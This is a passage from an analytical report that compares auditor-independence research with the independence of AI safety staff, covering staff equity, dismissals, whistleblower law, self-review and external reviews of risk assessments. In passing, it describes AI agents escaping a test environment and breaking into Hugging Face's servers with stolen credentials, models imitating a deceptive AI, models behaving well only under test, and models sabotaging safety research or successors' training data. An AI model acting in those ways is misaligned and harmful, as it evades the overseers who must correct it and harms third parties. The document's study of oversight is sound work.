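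In the second, every agent received the same fee and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, while others spent a few minutes chatting about their home towns and hobbies. Again the sides differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, and the acquaintance made no significant difference. (Real colleagues have years rather than minutes to become attached to one another.)

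The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. In the first experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the second, 57% of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and 25% were. Professionals can be even more confident. At the SEC's hearings in 2000, an accountants' representative testified that "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Bazerman and Loewenstein, in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, told the SEC that people often insist such research does not apply to them even after seeing overwhelming evidence. An outsider can learn very little from such an assurance, because biased and unbiased auditors would both give it.

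Moore and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their evidence, which is that the agents had already given their clients a one-sided figure and may have stuck close to it in private to avoid contradicting themselves. People tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they have said in public, so this could be another route to sincere bias. But it could also mean that some agents never believed the figure they wrote down. Also, no participant in any of the three experiments faced a lawsuit or lost a licence for a wrong judgment.

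### When advisers disclose a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people can give worse advice after warning others about their own bias. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, a news report on the research, 146 students took part as advisers or estimators. Six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06 each. Advisers could pick up a jar and study it for as long as they liked, then wrote a report for an estimator, who earned more for a more accurate guess.

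Decision Science News describes an experiment with three conditions. In the first, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the second, they earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the estimator did not know this. In the third, they also earned more from high guesses, but a note on each report disclosed it. Advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators who read the note discounted the advice, but not by enough, and could end up worse off than if they had not been told about the conflict.

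Cain and colleagues give two explanations. An adviser may feel that the warning makes exaggeration morally acceptable, or may exaggerate to offset the discount the listener will apply. The second is deliberate, so the experiment is weaker evidence about honest error than the valuation studies are. In later experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect or when their audience could punish bad advice. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* recounts that laws requiring drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors have also had mixed results. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. In states that publish the payments, they fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

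Readers of a developer's risk report already know who employs its writers. The experiment suggests that they will allow for this, but too little.

### What auditors' fees show

If a stake in the client biases judgment, auditors who earn more from a client should treat it more leniently. Researchers have tested this with real audits, usually by comparing the fees a firm earned from consulting and other extra services with some sign of leniency in its work. By 1999, such services accounted for 70% of the major accounting firms' profits.

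Studies of auditors do not favour the theory that high consulting fees bias their judgment. Moore and colleagues, who believe that the fees do harm, cite three studies in which high fees appeared to bias auditors and six that dispute this. DeFond and colleagues (2002) found no link between auditors' fees and lenient opinions. The evidence on other pressures is also indirect or inconclusive, including on whether fear of being dismissed by a client lowers audit quality and whether large audit firms resist clients better than small ones.

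Defenders of the profession respond to these findings by arguing that an audit firm that approves false accounts risks lawsuits and the loss of its reputation, which may cancel out the attraction of the fees. Moore and colleagues doubt that the opposing incentives balance, and argue that a distant and uncertain penalty influences an auditor less than a client in the room does. The firm and the individual also have different incentives. A large firm can lose almost any one client without serious harm, but the partner in charge of that client's audit may not be able to.

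The field studies are less damaging to the E-Settle result than they first appear, because they compare auditors with more and less money at stake, all hired by their clients. If being hired is what biases people, as the fixed-fee agents suggest, every auditor in the sample could be biased to the same degree, and comparing their fees could neither confirm the bias nor rule it out. The fee studies do count against the simpler idea that bias grows in proportion to the money at stake.

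### How far AI risk assessment resembles the experiments

Biased judgment starts with ambiguous evidence, and safety staff often work with it. If a model fails most of a test on planning a biological attack, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Someone who hopes to release the model can accept the failure at face value, then look for a flaw in the questions if the model does alarmingly well on the next test. The material is also complicated, and *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that negotiators became more biased when their background information was more complex.

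Feedback on the most serious risks is slow and may never come. Delaying a release costs the company money immediately, but the harm from wrongly judging a model safe might follow years later or, by luck, not at all. Auditors, by comparison, can learn of some mistakes when their clients go bankrupt. Feedback on less severe risks can be quick, such as when outsiders break a model's safeguards within days of its release. Staff who work on these risks have a better chance of discovering their own errors.

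The comparison is weaker for the preferred conclusion, which was obvious in the experiments because the researchers chose each person's side. Safety staff have a job that consists largely of looking for danger, and some joined because they already feared AI. A researcher who has warned about a risk for years may want to find it, and motivated reasoning would then lead her to exaggerate. She may also own shares that would rise after a successful release. The experiments give grounds to suspect bias in safety staff, but they don't predict which preference would be stronger, so the direction of the bias remains unsettled.

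Also, most participants were students or members of the public who spent about an hour on an unfamiliar case, for small sums. Safety staff have far more expertise and may spend weeks on one model. That might reduce bias, although years of experience made no difference in the experiment with 139 auditors. Safety staff also work with colleagues who can criticise a draft, which should correct a bias that the colleagues do not share.

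Researchers could detect the bias in these studies because they could compare participants' judgments with a judge's award, an expert panel's view or the judgments of a second group given the opposite role. Outsiders reading a developer's risk assessment usually have only the assessment, so bias would also be harder for them to detect.

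## Self-interest and intimidation: shares, careers and dismissal

Under the American rule, an auditor cannot own any shares or stock options in a client. The rule also counts what the auditor's spouse owns, and it applies to senior people who supervise the audit without examining the client's books themselves. AI developers, by contrast, pay their safety staff partly in company shares, as technology companies commonly do, so that employees will want the company to succeed.

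An auditor can sell a forbidden shareholding, but an employee often can't because much of hers is unvested, meaning the company has promised her shares she has not yet earned. Shares typically vest in stages over about four years, and someone who resigns or loses her job normally forfeits any unvested shares. Her shares therefore create a self-interest threat, because she gains when the price rises, and an intimidation threat, because she has a great deal to lose if her managers dismiss her.

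### Staff shares at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Nasdaq listing in November 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages nearly $44 million each, though early employees probably hold far more than recent recruits, and the total does not show how much belongs to safety staff.

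Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Some had already sold part of their holdings privately to investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. But an employee who sold the full 10% still held 90% of her shares, whose value depended on the company's next few releases.

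Before the listing, The Information reported that Anthropic might require all employees to sell their shares on preset schedules, which companies usually reserve for top executives and some finance and legal staff. According to *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO*, each schedule would fix the timing, amount and price of sales in advance. This would help with a problem peculiar to safety staff, who may learn of an alarming test result weeks before investors do and could otherwise sell before the news came out. It would do little about the self-interest threat, because an assessor whose next sale is due in March would still have a reason to hope that nothing delays a model in February.

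OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027, so employees who want to sell theirs mostly depend on occasional sales that the company arranges with investors. In one such sale, in October 2025, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. A safety finding that held back an important model just before one of these sales, or just before the listing, could cost staff more than the same finding at another time.

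Anthropic wants some of the people who oversee it to have no money at stake. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested". The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The filing also sets out a special class of stock for employees that carries votes on a few matters but no economic rights. An assessor who held only that class would have a say in the company without a financial interest in it, but employees also hold ordinary shares.

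### What a delay costs the assessor

Suppose an assessor has unvested shares worth $3 million. She concludes that a new model needs two more months of testing, the company postpones the release, and the share price falls by 2%. Her conclusion has cost her

$3,000,000 × 0.02 = $60,000.

Although nobody has offered her a bribe or threatened her, she would lose the money by doing her job properly, and she could work out the amount before writing her report.

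The sum leaves out many factors, some of which make her stake smaller. The company might overrule her, and if she thinks her report has a one-in-ten chance of causing the delay, her expected loss is $6,000. The price might also recover before her shares vest, in which case she loses nothing. She might never notice a 2% fall. By Dina's account, the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.5% shortly after opening on the morning Anthropic listed, so a change of that size is hard to trace to any one decision.

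Other omissions make it larger. She may also own vested shares, which would fall by the same proportion. A 2% fall in the value of a $1.5 trillion company is a loss of $30 billion, and she will have to defend her conclusion to colleagues and managers who share that loss.

The shares can also give her a reason to be careful. If releasing the model now carried a 4% chance of an accident that halved the share price, the expected loss from releasing it would be 2%, the same as the loss from waiting, and her shares would favour neither choice. This is a fair point in defence of staff equity, but it covers only harm that lowers the share price while she still owns the shares. If the model helps a stranger commit a crime and nobody traces it to the model, shareholders lose nothing. If the disaster comes five years later, she may have sold her shares. Safety staff are supposed to weigh harm to the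 public, and the share price reflects only the part of that harm that the company is likely to pay for.

The $60,000 is better evidence about independence in appearance than about independence in fact. An informed observer who knew the sum would have a definite reason to doubt her independence, but it does not measure how far her judgment will move. In the laboratory experiments with company valuations, even people on a fixed fee favoured their own side, so an assessor with no shares might be just as biased as one with $3 million of them.

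### Charity, wealth and reputation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged to donate shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match those donations. The sums are large enough to matter to investors. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, described an expense in the company's accounts that suggested enormous future donations.

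A pledge reduces what the assessor personally stands to lose. If she has promised 80% of her $3 million, the 2% fall costs her $12,000 and her chosen charities $48,000. If the company matches her gift share for share, the charities lose another $48,000, which raises the total loss to her and to causes she cares about from $60,000 to $108,000. Someone who gives to malaria prevention may count that loss in lives, and someone who gives to AI safety research may feel that a high share price makes the world safer. She might also find this motive harder to distrust than greed, since it is generous. An auditor could not keep a client's shares by promising them to charity. Once the auditor had given them away, the ownership rule would no longer apply to them, although she might still hope that the charity sold them at a good price.

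Suppose an employee has $40 million in a broad mixture of investments and another $3 million in company shares. A delay that lowers the share price by 2% costs her $60,000, which may mean nothing to her. She can also afford to be fired, so she is harder to intimidate than a colleague with a mortgage and no savings. Like the auditor who inherited shares from an aunt, she fails the formal rule but may be the best judge in the company. Much depends on how her wealth is invested, though. If the whole $40 million is in company shares, the same delay costs her $800,000. That is 2% of her fortune, the same proportion that a junior colleague loses if all his savings are in company shares.

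The third case is a non-financial self-interest threat. A researcher who studies how the newest models reason needs access to those models before release, a large amount of computing power, and colleagues who know how the company trained them. Only a few companies can provide all this, so she could give up every share and still lose her standing in the field if she had to leave.

Under Anthropic's scaling policy, outside reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Many employees could not meet that standard. But the effect of career interests on a researcher's judgement is less certain than that of shares, because she can also make her name by discovering a danger that others missed, if the company lets her publish it.

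A developer could pay cash instead of shares to the people who approve risk assessments, or exchange their shares for a fund that tracks the whole stock market. Some candidates would take better-paid jobs elsewhere. Those who stayed would face a smaller self-interest threat and have less to lose if dismissed, though researchers who need the company's models would depend on the company as much as before.

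### OpenAI's exit agreements

The assessor in the example loses $60,000 if her finding delays a model. If the developer dismisses her before her shares vest, she loses all $3 million, fifty times as much. The prospect of that loss can influence her even if the developer never mentions it.

For some years OpenAI had power even over its staff's vested shares. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

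Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, had left that April because he lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its models became more capable. He refused to sign. He said the equity he was putting at risk was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Within days of the report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it.

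Altman's statement that OpenAI never used the provision is relevant to how the company behaved, but it doesn't settle whether the provision deterred anyone, because a penalty that deters everyone never has to be imposed. Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence of his independence of mind, because he expected to lose a lot of money by refusing. The silence of those who signed is almost no evidence about theirs. Some may have had no criticism to make, and others may have had plenty. The ban on mentioning the agreement kept outsiders from suspecting that there was a difference.

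The agreements directly affected departing employees rather than assessments in progress, but they could still have influenced current staff. An employee who expects to leave one day, and knows she will then have to choose between her savings and her freedom to speak, has a reason to avoid becoming someone whose departure would worry the company.

### The dismissals in 2026

The dispute over three OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, is harder to judge. It followed an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

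On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that the three researchers no longer worked there. It told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they said that the stated reasons were pretexts and that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

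ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports details from two of them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information the three had shared.

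The public evidence is consistent with either account. A developer has good reasons to control information about its models, some of which would help thieves or attackers, and an employee who cares about safety can still break a sensible rule. But a company can also enforce such a rule selectively against people it finds inconvenient. To judge between the two accounts, an informed observer would want to know exactly what each researcher disclosed, whether a manager had approved it, and how OpenAI treated similar disclosures by employees outside the safety teams. For example, if a salesperson who had sent a customer equally sensitive material got only a warning, the researchers' account would become much more credible.

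The effect on colleagues depends less on who is right. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. As the people dismissed, they have an interest in saying so. But if the remaining staff do not know what the three were allowed to share, they have the same problem as outsiders. An employee who briefs METR may tell it less than she should, even if nobody tells her to hold back. A developer could reduce that threat and still protect its secrets by agreeing in writing beforehand what staff may share with an outside evaluator and who can approve exceptions.

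### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI developers, has since January 2026 protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This group is very close to what "safety staff" means here. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting certain concerns or use contracts to prevent such reports.

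The protection applies when an employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague in a covered role with the power to investigate.

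Journalists and outside evaluators are not on that list, so SB 53 alone would not have protected conversations with METR like the ones Korbak describes, though other employment law might have.

If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the law requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, give monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported the concern, and pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter.

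One gap in SB 53 particularly affects reports of biased judgment. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose an employee believes her colleagues have talked themselves into an optimistic risk assessment. If they are sincere and their reasoning is defensible, they may have broken no rule, and her report would have to meet the much higher standard of specific and substantial danger.

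The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, was broader. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and cover reports of security weaknesses that could let foreign powers steal AI technology. It would also cover reports of a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A whistleblower who won her case could get her job back with double back pay, and no employment agreement could waive her rights. For someone with $3 million in unvested shares, reinstatement could be worth far more than the back pay if she got the shares back too.

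### Reporting channels at Anthropic

Anthropic's own channel covers possible breaches of its scaling policy. Staff can report anonymously or by name, and the company promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the person from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update that includes reports the company found to be unsubstantiated, so directors should hear of an awkward complaint even if executives dismiss it. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly, though it need not tell the public.

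When Anthropic published its new procedure in March 2026, it explained that a February revision had added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. A junior employee who is not ready to accuse anyone may still be willing to ask a question.

The scaling policy also rules out both features of OpenAI's old exit agreements. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. If an agreement contains a non-disparagement clause, the employee may reveal that it exists.

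Despite these promises, the policy does not specify what happens to an employee's unvested shares if she makes a report and the company then dismisses her, giving another reason. The channel is also meant for breaches of the policy, but an assessment can follow every step of the policy and still be too optimistic. An employee who objects to such an assessment can say so in the internal comments on the report, but the policy's protection from retaliation covers only people who report noncompliance.

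## Self-review: assessing models one helped to build

An assessor who owns no shares in the company and has no fear of dismissal can still be a poor judge of a model she helped to build. Auditing rules treat this problem separately from financial conflicts of interest. The SEC's Rule 2-01 bars an accounting firm, regardless of the fee, from keeping an audit client's books, designing its accounting system or valuing its assets if the firm would later audit the results.

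### Two ways to miss a fault

Suppose an engineer who is thinking only of English speakers builds a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology. Months later she writes a test for the filter, and all her test questions are in English too. The filter passes, but the test has the same weakness as the filter because she made the same assumption in both. She isn't protecting her own work, and she would gladly fix the gap if she knew about it.

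Now suppose she does think of trying French, and the filter misses a fifth of the questions. Reporting the fault means admitting that her work is flawed, and perhaps reopening a decision that colleagues made because of her earlier assurances. She may persuade herself that few French speakers would ask such things. Her problem is reluctance to find fault, as it is for the auditor in the moral seduction theory when she can't object to this year's accounts without questioning what she approved last year.

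Blind spots and reluctance need different remedies, and taking away the engineer's shares would do little about either. A prize for every fault found might overcome her reluctance, but it wouldn't help with an assumption she doesn't know she is making. A colleague who takes no pride in the filter would be less reluctant, but if he also thinks only of English speakers, he will leave the same gap.

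In the company-valuation experiments, agents who stayed close to their own earlier figures may have done so out of loyalty to their clients, so the experiments don't show how much people favour a judgment merely because they made it.

### Where building and judging overlap

Making a model safe involves at least four jobs: training it to behave as the company intends (alignment training), building safeguards around it such as filters and monitoring, writing the tests, and deciding what the results mean.

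The same safety staff often have several duties, including building protections and testing models. Johannes Heidecke became OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his work covered alignment, rule-based systems for rewarding good behaviour in training, and the company's tests for dangerous abilities. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness team both assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Neither example shows that an individual assessed their own work, because a manager can assign building and testing to different people. But the manager is still responsible for both the protections and the tests of those protections.

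Training and testing can overlap even when no one does both. Anthropic (2025) disclosed that the training of its model Claude Opus 4 had included a negligible number of examples from a data-generating tool that the company also used to evaluate the model. Early versions of the model also sometimes imitated a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, probably because they had been trained on transcripts from that research. Anthropic largely eliminated the behaviour, but just by publishing their work, its safety researchers had changed a model that their colleagues would have to assess.

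The distance between builder and judge also varies. The table shows four degrees of separation, with the biology filter as the example.

| Who judges the filter | What the separation adds | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who built it | Nothing | Her blind spots and her reluctance |
| A teammate | Someone with less pride in the filter | Shared assumptions, a shared deadline and daily contact with the builder |
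| A separate team with the same manager | Its own plans and methods | A manager who wants the filter to work and the test to go well |
| A separate team under the same executive | A manager of its own, who can defend an unwelcome finding | An executive who controls both budgets and settles disputes |

Professional rules differ on whose work counts as self-review. The accountants' Code includes colleagues' work, so all four arrangements would create a self-review threat in an audit firm. The 12-month bar on internal auditors covers only activities the auditor herself was responsible for, so on its own it would rule out only the engineer.

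A reviewer from a separate team may still share the assumptions of the engineer who helped build the model. A teammate who spent ten years in a biology laboratory may notice more of that engineer's mistaken assumptions than a software engineer in another department would.

### Anthropic's pilot report and its two reviewers

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial run for the more formal risk assessments that Anthropic expected to need later. It assessed Claude Opus 4 for "sabotage risk", Anthropic's term for the danger that a model might act on its own against its developer's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote the report and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote a review for Anthropic's Alignment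 Stress-Testing team, and METR, an outside organization, wrote another.

Anthropic's own staff had designed the tests and monitoring that produced most of the evidence, so the company was reviewing itself, regardless of which employees wrote the report. Its safeguards against this were two reviewers, Anthropic's Stress-Testing team and METR. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, called the Stress-Testing team independent, although it was part of the same company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a detailed account of METR's access.

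| | Alignment Stress-Testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A separate team of Anthropic employees | An outside nonprofit with no financial relationship with Anthropic |
| Text of the report | Complete | Complete |
| Other evidence | The same information as the authors | Sample test data, internal evidence about the model's abilities, the Stress-Testing team's draft review, and answers from staff in writing and on calls |
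| Main limits | Its members work for the company under review | It interviewed only one employee under its plan for checking the company's answers, and could not verify some figures |
| Objections | Some of the framing | Three significant issues and nine minor ones |
| Verdict | Agreed with the conclusion | Agreed with the conclusion |

An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The totals fell after Anthropic revised the report and supplied more information. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so the drop doesn't equal the number of issues fixed.

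Three significant issues remained. METR questioned whether the model's written reasoning would reveal a bad motive if it had one. It thought Anthropic had been too confident in ruling out that the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. METR did not think any of these objections overturned the conclusion.

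METR's most useful contribution was probably a question about training. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and safety staff read that text for signs of bad intentions. If training has discouraged a model from writing such things down, their absence is less reassuring. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about this, and Anthropic replied that the pressure from training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic acknowledged that "internal miscommunications" on the subject became clear only in response to METR's questions, and that working with METR had sped up some changes in its practices.

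This looks much more like a blind spot than reluctance. The Stress-Testing team could see everything the authors could, but that helped little when some of what people inside the company believed was wrong. METR caught the error by making Anthropic confirm something that insiders had taken for granted. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5, and an internal team could adopt one too. The episode therefore supports asking basic questions at least as much as it supports hiring outsiders to ask them.

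To guard against deliberate misstatement, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its checklist, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it finished its review, and it found no substantial inconsistencies. A confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to read the review before publication, and METR reported that the company changed nothing.

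The pilot was an easy case in that no launch depended on its outcome. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May 2025, three months before METR began its official review, and had judged that the model was below the threshold at which its policy would require such a report. Both reviewers also agreed that the risk was low, so neither had to give the company very unwelcome news.

Anthropic used the same pair of reviewers for Claude Opus 4.6 and answered more than two dozen questions from METR (2026) during the review. In another review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. But outside review has not become automatic. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but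 had not.

### OpenAI's merger of safety and research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who also leads research. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo to staff. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety, and the safety teams would report to her. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. According to Stan, OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research lead once in the previous two years.

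Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), he added that safety work should be integrated with the development of the most advanced models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

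These are reasons for involving safety staff sooner, but they don't settle who should judge the finished model. Glaese leads alignment, and the people who test whether alignment has worked now report to her as well. If a test shortly before a launch suggested that the training had failed, the testers would have to bring her bad news about her own area. This would matter less if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group included members from outside Glaese's organisation, who would provide a check that the reporting line lacks.

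In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web noted in an update to Constantin's article that, in both accounts, senior staff in existing teams take responsibility for separate subjects. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether that is still a Preparedness team.

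The extent of self-review depends on how OpenAI divides the work within each subject. The company has moved to the closest degree of overlap if its cybersecurity lead both designs the safeguards against hacking and decides whether they are good enough, but not if separate people under Jain do the two jobs. Outsiders cannot tell from the company's statement which arrangement it has chosen.

Staff turnover makes the merger's effects harder to see. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four departures within about a month: Heidecke, chief futurist Joshua Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. A weaker assessment next year might reflect the new structure or just the loss of experienced people.

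The earlier arrangement did not fully separate alignment from testing either, since Heidecke's work already included both. OpenAI nevertheless disclosed that GPT-5.6, which it released in the week of the memo, showed concerning misbehaviour compared with earlier models. People who work under one executive can therefore report bad news. The company released the model anyway, so this case does not show whether they could stop a launch.

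### Why a developer might want the overlap

The engineer who built the biology filter knows which shortcuts she took and which questions still worry her. An outsider might need weeks to learn this, and a model may be on sale by then. Bowman said that most of the work on the pilot report went into gathering this kind of information. It meant talking to hundreds of people to find out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom that person would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. The whole exercise took about six months. Giving METR enough access to comment usefully took several attempts, because neither side knew at first exactly what METR should ask for.

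One of Bowman's examples shows both an advantage and a limit of inside knowledge. The assessment turned up a problem with file permissions that turned out to matter for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe it covered. An outsider might never have learned that the setting existed, but according to Bowman, nobody inside had been keeping track of it either until someone set out to assess the whole system.

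Separation can also reduce a safety team's influence. A team that first sees a model a week before launch can only approve it or ask for an expensive delay. A team that works beside the builders can get a dangerous flaw fixed months earlier, when the fix is cheap and nobody has announced a launch date. This is the best argument for Chen's reorganisation, since the public gains more from a safer model than from an impartial report on a dangerous one.

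However, access to information does not require overlap between reviewers and builders. The Stress-Testing team had all the information the authors had, but was not responsible for their report. A company can give its reviewers the same access to files, meetings and early versions of the model as the builders, without involving them in the design.

It is harder for reviewers to stay separate from a company they influence, because they become partly responsible for the results of any advice it follows. This applies even to METR, which suggested that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on the model's written reasoning in training. Anthropic moved in that direction with later models, so when METR next considers how far to trust such reasoning, it will partly be judging the effects of its own advice. The threat is slight, since METR did not train the models, but it would grow if METR advised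 on every stage of their development.

A large developer can reduce the conflict by having two safety teams. One works with the builders from the start, and the other sees everything but gives no advice until it has written down its verdict. The second team would sometimes watch a mistake develop that it could have prevented, so it would need an exception for urgent hazards. A smaller company may not have enough qualified people for two teams, and its best substitute is probably an outside reviewer with a long list of basic questions.

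### When models help to assess models

AI models now do some of this work. Anthropic says in a research post that it uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents inside the company and assess the alignment of newly trained models. Claude therefore helps both build and assess its successors.

The attraction of automated assessment is its scale. In Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4, an automated auditor tried many versions of each scenario to see whether any drew out bad behaviour, and automated tools searched more transcripts for signs of trouble than employees could have read. Employees also spent hundreds of hours interacting with the model and reviewed many of the results by hand.

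A model that assesses its successor can have the same blind spots as an engineer who tests her own filter. Two Claude models learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so the older one may overlook a fault that both share. Elsewhere in the pilot report, Anthropic argued that its experience with earlier models was reassuring because Opus 4 was similar enough to them. Greater similarity strengthens that argument but makes one model a weaker check on another. A model from a different developer might miss different faults, although the two companies would have to trust each other with unreleased systems.

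Reluctance is a less natural comparison, since a model has no salary or career to protect. Anthropic describes a more serious possibility, that in the worst case Claude models might actively undermine the company's alignment work, making the next generation less safe. Two of the pilot report's nine routes to catastrophe were sabotage of safety research and tampering with the training data of future models. METR's complaint that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotage was mainly about these two. Anthropic thought Opus 4 was very unlikely to have undermined its assessment, but expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of the methods it had used.

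METR recommended that Anthropic test its automated monitors on incidents that people had already identified, or on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. In both cases, people know the right answer before the test. Anthropic had tried something similar with its alignment tests, which caught the faults that researchers had planted in two such models. METR found this unsurprising because the planted faults were common and easy to trigger, and it doubted that the results revealed much about rarer or subtler faults.

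## Advocacy and the argument "better us than them"

Some safety staff believe that the world is safer because their employer exists. They think somebody will build extremely powerful AI anyway, so careful people should be among the first to do it. An employee who believes this may own no shares and may not have worked on the model she is assessing, but she still has a reason to hope it passes its tests, because a careful company that falls behind has less influence over what happens.

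Safety staff may argue their employer's case to recruits, journalists and legislators. Accountants would call this an advocacy threat, because an auditor who has argued a client's side in a dispute may find it hard to go back to doubting the client. The employer's case usually has four steps.

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. The total risk is lower if a more careful developer is at the front.
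3. A developer has to release models to stay at the front.
4. Releasing this model therefore lowers the total risk.

### Whether someone will build it anyway

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Karpf's reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), objects that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies gain by racing.

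Each developer is also part of the reason the others expect AI to arrive anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. Several people at OpenAI said in 2026 that they wanted to slow down. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. His colleague Jakub Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). If rivals would slow down once they trusted one another, the race continues only because each expects the others to keep racing.

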